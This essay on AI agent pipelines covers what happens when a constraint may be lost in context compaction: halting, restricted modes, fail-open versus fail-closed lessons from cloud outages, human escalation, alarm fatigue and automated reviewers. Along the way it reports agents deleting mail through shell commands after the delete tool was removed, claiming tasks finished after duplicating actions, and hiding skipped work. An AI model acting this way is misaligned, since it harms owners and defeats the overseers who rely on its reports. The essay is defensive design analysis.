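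Such a summary distinguishes a halt from a crash or a retry loop. For the payment run, it could record that the software stopped because it couldn't confirm the rule about Hartley, with 120 invoices paid, one unknown and 79 pending. Another program could use this to fetch the rule and resume. After a crash, someone would first have to work out which suppliers had been paid, and an agent stuck in a retry loop might still be paying them.

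*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports this contrast in a pilot study of 47 runs. The agents all used a small model with eight billion parameters, and the test had five questions that each required four linked facts. Agents without outside checks answered none of the questions and never declined one. They ran until they reached a 12-step limit or, without that limit, repeated the same tool call until the model provider cut them off. One version with outside checks answered four questions and declined the fifth with a recorded reason, and a second round gave identical results.

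The checked agents also had code that blocked identical repeat tool calls, which could have prevented the loops without the checks. Afoud and Wu set out to study confident wrong answers, but the small model never produced any, so that part of the study had a null result. In informal runs with two larger models, agents without checks ended normally, so the loops may be mainly a problem of weak models. On harder questions, though, some of those runs ended with fluent answers that the evidence did not support.

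A recorded reason also doesn't make a halt useful if the agent halts most of the time. When Afoud and Wu added a planning stage to the checked agent, it stopped with a stated reason in nine of ten runs and answered only one question.

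## Degraded modes: carrying on with fewer powers

An agent can often continue much of its work when one rule is in doubt. Yue's agent could have kept reading mail and building its list while any deletions waited, and she would have come back to a nearly finished job. Choosing which powers to remove is hard because the software may not know what the missing rule was.

### What can still go wrong under each restriction

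A pipeline can restrict an agent in several ways, and it can combine them.

| Restriction | What continues in the inbox | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only work | Reading, searching and listing | The agent opens or discloses private mail |
| Reversible actions only | Archiving and labeling as well | Nobody notices a mistake in time to undo it |
| Drafting into a queue | The agent proposes deletions and the software holds them | Someone releases deletions that are out of date or forbidden |
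| Isolating the affected branch | Work in the owner's other accounts | The lost rule applied there too |
| Reverting to the last good rules | All work, under an earlier set of rules | Newer rules are missing |

Limiting an agent to read-only work is the simplest restriction to describe, but it needs firm enforcement. Removing the delete tool would not have stopped Yue's agent, which ran commands to trash her mail. Replacing the agent's mail credential with a read-only one is safer, because the mail server then refuses every deletion however the agent requests it. Some actions that look like reading also change things. Loading the images in an email can reveal to the sender that someone opened it, and following an "unsubscribe" link can cancel a subscription.

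Allowing reversible actions lets the agent do more. The software can add to these actions by replacing permanent ones with reversible ones, for example by moving mail to a holding folder instead of deleting it. It then has to record where each message came from. If an agent archives 3,000 messages from 40 folders without that record, the owner can technically put them back but will probably never manage it. A reversible action can also do harm before it is undone. For example, the owner may miss a deadline because the reminder was out of sight for a day.

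A queue is useful when most of the remaining actions are doubtful. The agent requests deletions as usual, and the software stores each request and replies that it is pending. The queue should store message identifiers rather than searches, because a search such as "newsletters older than a year" could match different mail by the time someone releases it. The software should also recheck each message before release, in case a new reply has arrived in an old thread. Most importantly, it has to compare the queue with the restored rule. The agent may have drafted those deletions without the rule, so approving the whole batch could cause the violations that the queue had prevented.

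Isolating a branch would have suited Yue's instruction, since she wanted the agent to wait in one inbox and keep archiving in others. It is a poor fit for a rule like "never delete mail from my lawyer", which covers every account. The branches must also be separate in practice, because if the isolated agent writes its notes to a memory file that the other agents read, they may continue with the same mistaken instructions.

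Reverting to the last good rules means restoring the set that most recently passed a survival check. Suppose a set passed at 9:00. At 9:30 the owner added "keep everything from the bank", and at 10:00 she lifted a ban on deleting newsletters. If the software reverts at 10:15, the newsletters stay a little longer than necessary, which does little harm, but the bank's emails lose their protection. The old set may also contain a permission she has since withdrawn. A cautious pipeline would restore only the old prohibitions, add any newer ones it can find in her later messages, and queue deletions until it has her current instructions.

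### Covering what the lost rule covered

A well-enforced read-only mode fully protects the owner if the lost rule was "do not delete anything until I confirm", but gives no protection if it was "do not open the letters from my doctor". The share of the risk that remains under a restriction can therefore be close to zero for one rule and close to one for another, and this share largely decides whether restricting is better than halting.

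Rules about disclosure are especially hard to protect this way. An agent that can read mail and search the web can disclose a private message by copying part of it into a search query or by requesting a web address that contains the text, and the software may log both actions as reads. The agent can also reveal a secret without sending or deleting anything, for example if it writes "three messages from the fertility clinic, probably safe to delete" in the list of suggestions and saves the list in a document that the owner's assistant can open.

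The right restriction depends on how much the pipeline can find out about the missing rule. If a judge is unsure about one named constraint, the software can remove only the tools that constraint governs. It can look these up, as Santos-Grueiro's registry does when it selects rules for a prompt. If the check never ran, any rule could be missing, so the software should block every action with an outside effect and limit reading to material the task plainly needs. If the owner is likely to have set privacy rules, even that may allow too much, and halting is safer.

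The restriction also has to follow the task when the agent delegates, because a read-only agent can still cause a deletion by briefing a second agent with full access. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture in which an agent can never pass on more authority than it has, and in which the software records each transfer so it can be traced later. It also lists six possible responses to doubtful evidence: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, fall back to an alternative, escalate or terminate. The list omits continuing with fewer permissions, although the delegation rule would make that easier to enforce.

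### Designs with stated levels

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs a solar telescope in eastern China. Three helper agents report on cloud, image quality and possible solar flares, and a language model decides what to observe. The researchers designed the system for remote stations with unreliable connections, so they specified in advance what happens when the model becomes unavailable.

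| Level | Who or what decides | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote language model | Normal operation |
| 1 | A language model at the station, using plain data summaries from the helper agents | The remote model or the network fails |
| 2 | The telescope's original rule-based scheduler | The local model fails too |
| 3 | A human observer | Nothing else works |

A monitoring program keeps testing the connection to the remote model. After three failures in a row, each with a five-second limit, the system drops to Level 1 in less than a minute. One successful call returns it to Level 0. The software logs every change of level with the time. Tong and colleagues have not yet benchmarked the local model, because the station still needs the hardware for it. This matters because they plan to run the finished system entirely on that model.

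These levels change who makes the decisions but leave the agent's permissions as they were. That is sensible when the network fails, but it would not help an agent that had lost a rule, because a model without the rule still answers promptly and would pass the monitor's test. Switching models could even make a violation more likely, as Xu and colleagues found when they gave work to a cheaper model. The condition for returning to normal would also need to change. A single successful call is good evidence that the connection works again, but the pipeline needs a new survival check before assuming that a rule is back.

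Level 2 is more useful to a pipeline that has lost a constraint. The older control system, which ran the telescope for two and a half years, follows fixed rules that no summary can alter. For an inbox, the equivalent would be an ordinary mail filter that files newsletters by sender. The filter would not contain Yue's instruction, so somebody has to make sure in advance that its rules are acceptable without it.

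*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) takes a stricter approach with robots. It proposes a program that compares each action a language model suggests with a mission that an operator has signed. If the signature is invalid, a field is missing, the robot's state data is out of date or an error occurs, the program rejects the action and gives a reason. The robot cannot continue its mission until the problem is resolved, but it may have a small set of preapproved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for human help.

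The emergency actions keep people and equipment safe while the task waits. They suit robots for which an immediate stop is dangerous, such as one carrying a heavy load. A short list of these actions is not enough by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that the same command can have different physical consequences depending on the robot's state. Opening a gripper could free a trapped hand or drop a box on someone's foot. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore put the emergency actions in a separate policy with narrow conditions on when the robot may use each one.

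They also warn that letting the robot's controller carry out whatever the language model suggested when the authorization program crashes would undo the whole design. Every command to the motors has to pass through the program. An agent pipeline needs the same arrangement for its action gate, along with its own short list of emergency actions. For the inbox, these could include saving the list of suggestions, releasing any lock on the mailbox and notifying the owner.

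### The case for letting traffic through

Cloud companies have a strong argument against blocking when a check fails, because their own checks have caused outages for customers who had done nothing wrong. For example, Google's Service Control crashed in June 2025. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the crash to code that Google had added two weeks earlier. Google released the code one region at a time, but no policy used the faulty part until June 12, so the gradual release never tested it.

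Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had used a built-in switch to turn off the new code everywhere. Recovery still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice. Some got no warning from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google's cloud.

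Google promised to make Service Control fail open. It also promised to split the service into isolated functions, so that one broken check would no longer stop every request. The isolation may matter more than failing open, because Service Control checks both quotas and authorization, and failing open is much riskier for authorization. Google's stated plan does not distinguish between the two checks, but once the functions are separate, engineers can choose a different default for each.

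Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, had its worst outage since 2019 on November 18, 2025. A database change more than doubled the number of entries in a file that the company's bot detector uses (Cloudflare, 2025). The detector normally used about 60 entries and had a limit of 200. When the new file exceeded the limit, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and visitors saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once engineers had replaced the file with an earlier copy.

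The older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. The software only seemed to degrade gracefully, because it had replaced a missing score with a value that other programs treated as real. Gemini CLI's optional check makes the opposite mistake when it turns an error into an approval. Both programs needed a separate value for "no answer".

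Cloudflare Access, the part of Cloudflare's network that controls who can enter a company's internal applications, failed closed during the outage. It could not authenticate most users, so they got an error page, and no one whose login failed reached the application. Of the affected services, Access is the most similar to a check on what an agent may do.

A shorter outage followed on December 5, when about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. Engineers had used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, to turn off an internal testing tool. Cloudflare reported that the switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule of that type. This time it exposed an error that had been in the code for years. A degraded mode can fail the same way if developers have tested it only on the easy cases.

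After this outage, Cloudflare announced what it called "fail-open" error handling. If a configuration file was corrupt or too large, the software would log the problem, then either use a known good version or let traffic through without a score. By May 2026 the policy had become more selective. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a preference for the last good configuration, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is none, engineers decide case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot detector now rejects a file it cannot read and keeps the old one, or lets visitors through if it has no old one.

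Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that decisions like these trade one risk for another. Cloudflare was trying to improve security when it made the changes that led to both outages. Letting visitors through when the bot detector fails brings back some of the risk that the detector reduces. For most websites this is clearly a good trade, because an hour of extra bots does much less harm than an hour offline.

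### Why an agent's lost rule may be different

When Cloudflare's bot detector crashes, a website's visitors stay the same, and most still have legitimate reasons to be there. An agent, however, can change at the moment its check fails, because one faulty summary can both remove the rule from the agent's context and leave a judge unable to reach a verdict. The agent is then more likely to do something forbidden while nothing is checking it.

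Other protections also tend to remain when a cloud check fails open. A visitor who gets past the bot detector still has to log in before reaching private data. But an agent has usually logged in already, with its owner's full access to the mailbox, so the lost instruction may have been the only thing preventing a deletion. The owner may not be able to recover deleted mail, whereas a website can recover from an hour of unwanted traffic.

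The argument for carrying on is much stronger when only the checker has failed. Suppose a survival check passes at 9:00 and the checking service goes offline at 9:20. If no step has shortened or rewritten the agent's context in between, the rule is still there and the pipeline can rely on the earlier result, much as Cloudflare continues with its last readable file. The pipeline only has to record when the context last changed and make sure that new text is added without replacing anything. The earlier result is no longer valid after the next compaction.

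A pipeline can also apply "fail stale" to the summary itself. It can discard a new summary it cannot verify and let the agent continue from the full history, provided the context window still has room. The rule then stays in the agent's context, and the agent keeps all its powers. Meanwhile, the pipeline can write a second summary or fetch the owner's exact words from storage.

Cloudflare's other changes suggest ways to keep a single fault from affecting every agent. The company now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. It also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first. A company with thousands of agents could try a new summarizer on a small share of them and measure how many constraints survive before giving it to the rest. Otherwise a bad update could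 put every agent into degraded mode at once, or remove the same kind of rule from all of them without warning.

People also need access that does not depend on the broken part. During the November outage, many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was down. Security controls also slowed Cloudflare's own engineers. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important services and practiced using it with more than 200 staff. Yue had a similar problem on a smaller scale when she could not use her phone to stop her agent.

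Returning to normal also needs care. When Cloudflare restored its bot file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the page where customers manage their settings, and Google's software overloaded a database as it restarted. If an agent has queued 5,000 deletions, the software should release a few and confirm that they comply with the restored rule before continuing. Releasing them all at once could strain the mail server and would leave no time to catch a mistake that the earlier checks missed.

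### Reporting what the agent did not do

*AutoManifold* (Susam, Kang and Mu, 2026) describes a pipeline that always returns an output. Its agents write algorithms that turn complex data into two-dimensional maps, in which similar items appear close together. If the code for a new algorithm fails, another agent makes up to two attempts to repair it. If both fail, the pipeline uses t-SNE, a standard method. This is reasonable for a map, because a poor one deletes nothing and the user can throw it away.

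The pipeline records whether it used a fallback and why, so nobody who reads the record will credit a new algorithm with results that t-SNE produced. The record is less useful to someone who asked for a particular kind of map. On a dataset of blood cells, an algorithm that AutoManifold designed to preserve distances had a distortion score of 0.29, while a tuned version of t-SNE scored 0.43 (lower is better). A user who asked for accurate distances and received the t-SNE map would not get what they requested, and the map would look normal.

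The record may also miss failures at earlier stages. When an agent's reply remains unreadable after a repair attempt, the pipeline replaces it with an empty result and continues. The final algorithm could then be based on an incomplete analysis of the data without being counted as a fallback. For an agent managing an inbox, even a complete record would not be enough, because it would not restore mail the agent had deleted under a fallback rule. The software has to withhold the doubtful action and then report that it did so.

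Leaving that report to the agent is risky. In Li's tests with simulated services, agents that had duplicated an action still reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so an agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

An agent in a degraded mode can mislead the owner by leaving out what it could not do. Suppose the software stops an agent from opening one folder, and the agent suggests files to delete from all the others. If it does not mention the blocked folder, the work will look finished, and the owner will probably assume that the folder contained nothing worth deleting.

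The software should therefore write the label itself, using its own log of what it allowed and withheld. For the inbox, the label could state that the agent read 412 of 460 messages and suggested 96 deletions, none of which has happened. It should also include the rule in doubt, the time of the compaction, and what would end the restriction. The label belongs at the top of the list, where the owner will see it before acting on the list. A general warning such as "results may be incomplete" would leave the owner to guess which messages the agent had skipped.

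When another agent will use the list, the label also needs an instruction. In Sun and colleagues' repair experiment, describing a missing approval barely reduced forbidden actions, while an explicit stop label eliminated them. An agent that receives 96 "suggested deletions" could treat them as approved, so the label should tell it not to delete the messages until the owner confirms. The software has to keep this label outside the part of the history it compacts, because a summary could drop the label just as it dropped the original rule.

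A precise record also lets someone repair the effects of degraded work later. During the November outage, Cloudflare's email security service kept delivering mail after it lost access to one of its sources of information about senders. It detected spam less accurately and failed to move some messages automatically. Cloudflare later reviewed and corrected every message affected by the failed moves, which it could do only because it could identify them.

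## Asking a person: attention, delay and silence

Only the owner can settle some doubts. In the payment run, the owner told the agent not to pay Hartley until she had checked the supplier's new bank details. Suppose that at 5:18 pm, when the next invoice is from Hartley, a compaction shortens this instruction to "Hartley's details under review". One judge accepts the new wording as the same rule and another does not, so the verdict is unknown. The software finds her original message in the stored history, but also a later one that reads "Hartley is sorted, thanks". This may mean that she has checked the bank details, or it may refer to a late delivery.

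The software holds the payment and sends her a question. It can keep paying other suppliers, because only one named rule is in doubt.

### What makes a question answerable

Many current prompts would not help a person decide whether to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products and research, found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 of those the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

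When a rule may be missing, even a clear description of the action is not enough. "Pay Hartley $8,400" is an ordinary request, and nothing in it reveals that a rule ever existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For the Hartley payment, the message could contain the following:

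| Part of the message | What the owner sees |
|---|---|
| Original rule | "Don't pay Hartley until I've checked their new bank details" (your message, 9:12 am) |
| Pending action | Pay $8,400 to Hartley's new account; the bank may be unable to reverse it |
| Evidence of loss | The agent's notes now read "Hartley's details under review", and two checks disagree about whether this still forbids payment |
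| Possible change | You wrote "Hartley is sorted, thanks" at 4:40 pm |
| Choices | Restore the rule, revise it or withdraw it |
| Without a reply | The payment stays on hold; the invoice is due at noon tomorrow |

If she restores the rule, the software puts her exact words back into the agent's context. If she revises it, perhaps to "pay Hartley, but only to the old account", the new wording replaces the old in the registry. Withdrawing the rule releases this payment and later ones. An "approve" button would leave it unclear whether she was allowing one payment or lifting the rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar distinction between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, and warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

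The software should write this message itself, because the agent works from the doubtful summary and may argue persuasively for going ahead. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier to keep the agent from persuading it, and a hurried person is probably no harder to persuade than the classifier. The person's answer should apply only to the payment she saw. If the agent then changes the amount or the account, the software has to ask again.

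### What happens if nobody replies

Before the software asks the owner to approve a payment, it needs a rule for what to do if she doesn't answer. She might reply in ten seconds, or she might have left at five. The software can keep holding the payment, cancel it, ask a deputy, or treat an hour of silence as permission and pay.

If the software pays after an hour without a reply, the design is fail-open, however good the message to the owner is. If the owner misses the deadline for 30% of questions, 30% of the doubtful payments go out unreviewed, mostly at night and on weekends, when nobody is watching the agent either. Holding the payment instead makes the design fail-closed, so silence causes a delay and perhaps a late fee. Asking a deputy only postpones the choice between paying and holding, since the deputy may not reply or may not know whether anyone has checked the bank details.

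When Claude Code's auto mode has blocked too many actions, it normally turns to the user, but if it is running without a user present, it ends the process. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a prototype that asks the user whenever its classifier fails or has low confidence. This protects the user only if the prompt waits for an answer. If a developer added a timeout that approved the action, the action would go ahead whenever the classifier failed and the user didn't answer in time.

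Holding is the wrong default for some actions, such as switching a backup job back on. The designer has to choose the default for each kind of action, and the question has to go out early enough for the person to respond. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises setting industrial alarms so that operators have time to respond before conditions get worse. If an invoice is due at noon, a question sent at 11:55 leaves too little time.

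Approving a request without thinking has the same effect as letting the pipeline proceed when nobody answers. The pipeline waits as designed, receives an approval and makes the payment, although nobody has considered the rule. Escalation therefore works as a fail-closed design only if people consider the rule before approving.

### How people answer agents

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

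The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of auto mode. Real users may therefore do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, though they did not know what the study was measuring.

People in Yan's experiment were much stricter. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's requests, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They read plain-language descriptions and spent about eight seconds on each decision. While 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, only 35% approved the deletion.

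| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40% |
| A model first, then the person if needed | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46% |
| Rules the person had set, then the person if needed | 10.9 | 39.6% | 67% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter, at least in a session lasting minutes. The people who set their own rules blocked the least. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They usually said yes when asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

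These participants may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything objectionable, but Yan's design cannot establish this. Yan also recruited some members of the group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, the result suggests caution about pipelines that ask the user whenever they are in doubt. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so users' satisfaction with a permission system is weak evidence of how well it protects them.

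Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the increase in automatic approval may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

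Stepping in when something looks wrong is a reasonable way to catch visible mistakes, but it catches a lost rule only if the person watching remembers the rule and can act faster than the agent, which Yue could not do.

Many users have also switched off some of the questions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Saving time is one motive, as it is when people bypass machine guards. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 105 file reports that involved user review.

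Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and people may overestimate their own attention, since Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands most of the time.

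Users may engage more with a question when it concerns something they have an opinion about. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This gap does not measure how well people spot danger, because rejecting a plan often just means wanting a different one. The Hartley message quotes the owner's words to her, so it may resemble a plan more than a command, but none of these experiments tested a question about a lost rule.

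### Evidence from hospitals, ships and control rooms

Research on alarms follows people through longer working days than most agent studies do, but the task differs from approving an agent's actions. When a hospital monitor sounds an alarm, for example, a nurse decides whether to check on the patient. The numbers therefore do not transfer to agent pipelines, although the patterns may.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward needed no action. The researchers timed responses to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes if the patient's equipment had produced fewer than 30 alarms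 that needed no action in the previous two hours, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more.

On the ward, the median barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Nurses answered 95% of alarms within 29 minutes in the quietest category and within 70 minutes in the busiest. Reporting only a pipeline's typical response time would hide this kind of deterioration. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so busy nurses with sicker patients may explain some of the delay.

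In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received computer reminders about vaccines, tests and similar care. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months.

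That last finding differs from the steep decline among Anthropic's testers, perhaps because a reminder during a visit is less disruptive than dozens of prompts in one session. Repetition looks like the more dependable warning sign. If Hartley has six invoices in the run, the software should ask about the rule once and apply the answer to all six.

Control rooms have a rough limit on how many alarms one person can handle. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that 1999 guidelines from a British association of equipment users set a goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes. Two per ten minutes are manageable, and five are likely to be excessive. A person supervising 20 agents that each ask one question an hour gets about 3.3 questions per ten minutes, which is between those two levels. But answering a question about a lost rule takes longer than acknowledging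 an alarm. If each answer took five minutes, the 20 questions that arrive every hour would take 100 minutes to answer.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that two operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. In the preceding hours, operators had missed liquid building up in a vessel while alarms arrived every two or three seconds.

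Fixing the causes of alarms can help more than asking people to pay attention. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, analyzed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 vessels. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), engineers cut alarms on one cruise ship by almost half in six months by correcting valves, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems. The ten most frequent alarms accounted for nearly 40% of the total. A team overwhelmed by questions about lost rules should find out which summarizer or which kind of rule produces most of them before hiring more reviewers.

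### When every agent asks at once

A power cut on December 20, 2025, hit nearly one-third of San Francisco and stranded Waymo's driverless cars. The cars coped well at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director told city supervisors that as the outage continued into the evening, the cars' requests for remote confirmation overloaded the staff who answer them. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to depots in groups.

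Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". Asking for confirmation is sensible for one uncertain car, but it fails when a single cause makes many cars uncertain at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, which can be plenty if requests are rare and independent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the queue of requests was.

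For example, ten reviewers who each need five minutes per request can clear 120 requests an hour. If 300 requests arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, the team is busy less than a third of the time. If all 300 arrive at once, clearing them takes two and a half hours, and the average wait for an answer is about 78 minutes. If another 100 arrive every hour while the team works, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes 15 hours to clear.

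Suppose also that each request has a ten-minute deadline. The team answers 20 in time, and the other 280 get the default for unanswered requests. If the default is to proceed, a fault that makes 300 agents escalate lets 280 of them act without review. An attacker who can trigger many escalations could flood the reviewers and wait for the deadline. If the default is to hold, 280 actions are delayed, which is better for payments but was a poor outcome for cars standing in traffic.

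The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that, in at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. An agent pipeline should therefore keep its emergency stop separate from the queue for ordinary questions. It may also need a second way to reach people, since the power cut disabled cellular networks, according to Axios.

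According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now send one instruction to its whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars at dark signals do not need to ask. An agent pipeline could similarly group its questions by cause. If one faulty summarizer produced 300 doubtful summaries, an engineer could replace it, and the software could recheck all 300 agents against their stored rules. Only the cases that still needed an owner's decision would remain in the queue.

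One answer cannot settle those remaining cases, though, because each owner may have set a different rule, whereas drivers at a dark traffic signal should all do much the same thing. An engineer who approved all 300 pending actions because "the checker was down" would release the Hartley payment along with the rest.

### Batching, risk tiers and automated reviewers

Batching reduces interruptions by combining many questions into one. The owner of an inbox could review 40 proposed deletions at lunch instead of answering 40 prompts during the morning. But one click approves everything, and a single bad item is easy to miss. If she checks five of the 40 at random, she has a 12.5% chance of finding it. Batching works better when the software groups deletions under the rule in doubt, so that she decides about the rule first and can open the exceptions.

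Risk tiers reserve a person's attention for the actions that could do the most harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) used modeling to show that escalating more actions can make a system less safe, because each question tires the reviewer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer matches the catch rates among Anthropic's testers, 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviewed and 5% afterward. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 stops about 0.6 of the ten dangerous actions on average. If the software asks only about the 40 riskiest actions, and these include six of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops about one of the ten, which is still few but nearly twice as many.

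Hospital evidence also gives some support to tiers. In a later study by Bonafide's team, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. However, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the evidence for tiered computer alerts comes only from single-site studies.

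Tiers fail when the software puts an action in the wrong one. Yan tested a model that sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to a person cut this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its dangerous errors, and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Software that has lost Yue's instruction also has no basis for moving archiving out of a low tier.

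Automated reviewers do not tire. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so having both review every command would have raised the total to 89.6%. A second review by an inattentive person therefore adds almost nothing.

Those commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a forbidden payment to Hartley looks like any other payment. The classifier is worse at judging what a user has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in an earlier test, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It might, for example, treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without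 doing more harm than good, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

An automated reviewer could therefore answer most routine questions and leave the owner with the few that depend on her intentions. For the Hartley payment, it could compare the new account number with the supplier's records and flag a mismatch, but the owner would still have to explain what she meant by "sorted".
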